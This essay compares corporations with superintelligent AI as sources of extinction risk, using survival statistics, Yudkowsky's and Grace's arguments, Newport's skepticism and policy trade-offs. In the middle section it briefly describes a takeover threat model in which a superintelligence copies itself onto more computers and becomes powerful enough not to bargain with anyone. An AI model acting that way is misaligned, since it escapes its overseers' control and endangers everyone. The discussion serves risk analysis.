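Our survival is some evidence that companies aren't very dangerous, even though we couldn't have observed our own extinction. Philosophers often illustrate this reasoning with a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss, because his survival is far more likely if they did. The reasoning seems right, though not everybody accepts it.

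How strong the evidence is depends on the size of the risk and the length of the record:

chance of surviving = (1 − yearly risk)^years

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 96% |

Large trading companies have existed for about 400 years. If all of those years count, a yearly risk of 1% is very hard to believe. But no company in 1700 had any means of killing everyone, so perhaps only the last century counts, and then the record is much weaker evidence. Either way, it is little evidence against a yearly risk of 0.1%, which would still mean a chance of almost 10% per century.

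We can learn more from disasters that left survivors. Suppose companies cause a sudden disaster as deadly as Bhopal once every 20 years, and that disasters ten times as deadly are five times as rare. A disaster that killed eight billion people would then happen about once every 500,000 years. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that companies will keep using the same kinds of technology. A gas leak from a pesticide plant can't kill everyone, but a new virus made by a company might.

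So the record is decent evidence that companies run by people, with the technology they have had, are unlikely to end humanity soon. It provides little evidence about AI systems that meet the four premises, just as centuries of gunpowder accidents provided little evidence about nuclear weapons.

### Are companies the real danger?

In Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy*, Yudkowsky parodies the idea that anything with a precedent must be harmless. In the parody, someone argues that society already manages hydrogen bombs, which produce enormous heat by fusing light elements, so it should be able to manage a supernova too. Putting both in one category doesn't mean that the same methods will work on both.

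This objection doesn't defeat Grace's argument. If somebody argued that supernovas are dangerous because they fuse light elements, the hydrogen bomb would be a fair counterexample. It would show that the argument needed to mention the amount of energy, but supernovas would be just as deadly. Grace uses companies in the same way, to find what an argument is missing. Yudkowsky supplies much of what she asks for. Arbital lists ways in which a superintelligence might differ from a company, including that it could copy itself as more computers became available, and that it could become strong enough not to need to bargain with anyone.

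The same warning applies to people who are worried about AI. Putting AI in the same category as the Spanish conquerors doesn't make it dangerous unless it has the advantages that made them dangerous.

Other writers use the comparison to argue that companies are the real threat and that AI is a distraction. Stross and Chiang lean this way. Yudkowsky replied that they first have to show that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. The computer scientist Cal Newport tries to do this in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a response to Anthropic employees who had said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, but that companies can do harm by trying.

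If Newport were right about that, it would make sense to worry about the companies instead. But he would need very strong evidence, because AI has recently done things many experts thought were decades away. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to be confident that the same companies can't build AI that is better than people at everything, though it doesn't show that they can.

The two dangers overlap, because companies are building the most advanced AI. One reader of Grace's post imagined someone 500 years ago warning against the invention of corporations, on the grounds that their aims would differ from humanity's and that this would eventually destroy life on Earth. If AI built by corporations causes a catastrophe, that person will have been right, and corporations will have avoided catastrophe only until they developed a sufficiently dangerous product.

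Ordinary corporate failings could make an AI disaster more likely. A company that finds worrying behaviour in its best model has the same reason to keep quiet that Exxon had about climate change. If it delays the release, a competitor may take its customers. Developers could cause a disaster by accepting a little more risk than they would without competitors, even if nobody at the company wants that outcome and the AI is no worse than they expected.

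AI can make companies harder to control. A commenter on the AI Impacts list points out that governments already struggle to tax multinational companies, which can afford large teams of accountants to find gaps in the rules. A company with advanced AI could search far harder for gaps, in safety law as well as tax law. Tax authorities could use AI too, but they would have to close every important gap, because the company needs only one.

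Even so, a policy that reduces one danger can increase the other. Suppose a government breaks up the largest AI developer into five companies. Each has less money for lobbying and less power over its customers, which should reassure anyone who mainly fears corporations. But the five companies now have to race each other, so each has a stronger reason to skip a month of safety tests. If the government instead merges every developer into one closely supervised project, the race ends, but whoever runs the project has more power than any company has ever had.
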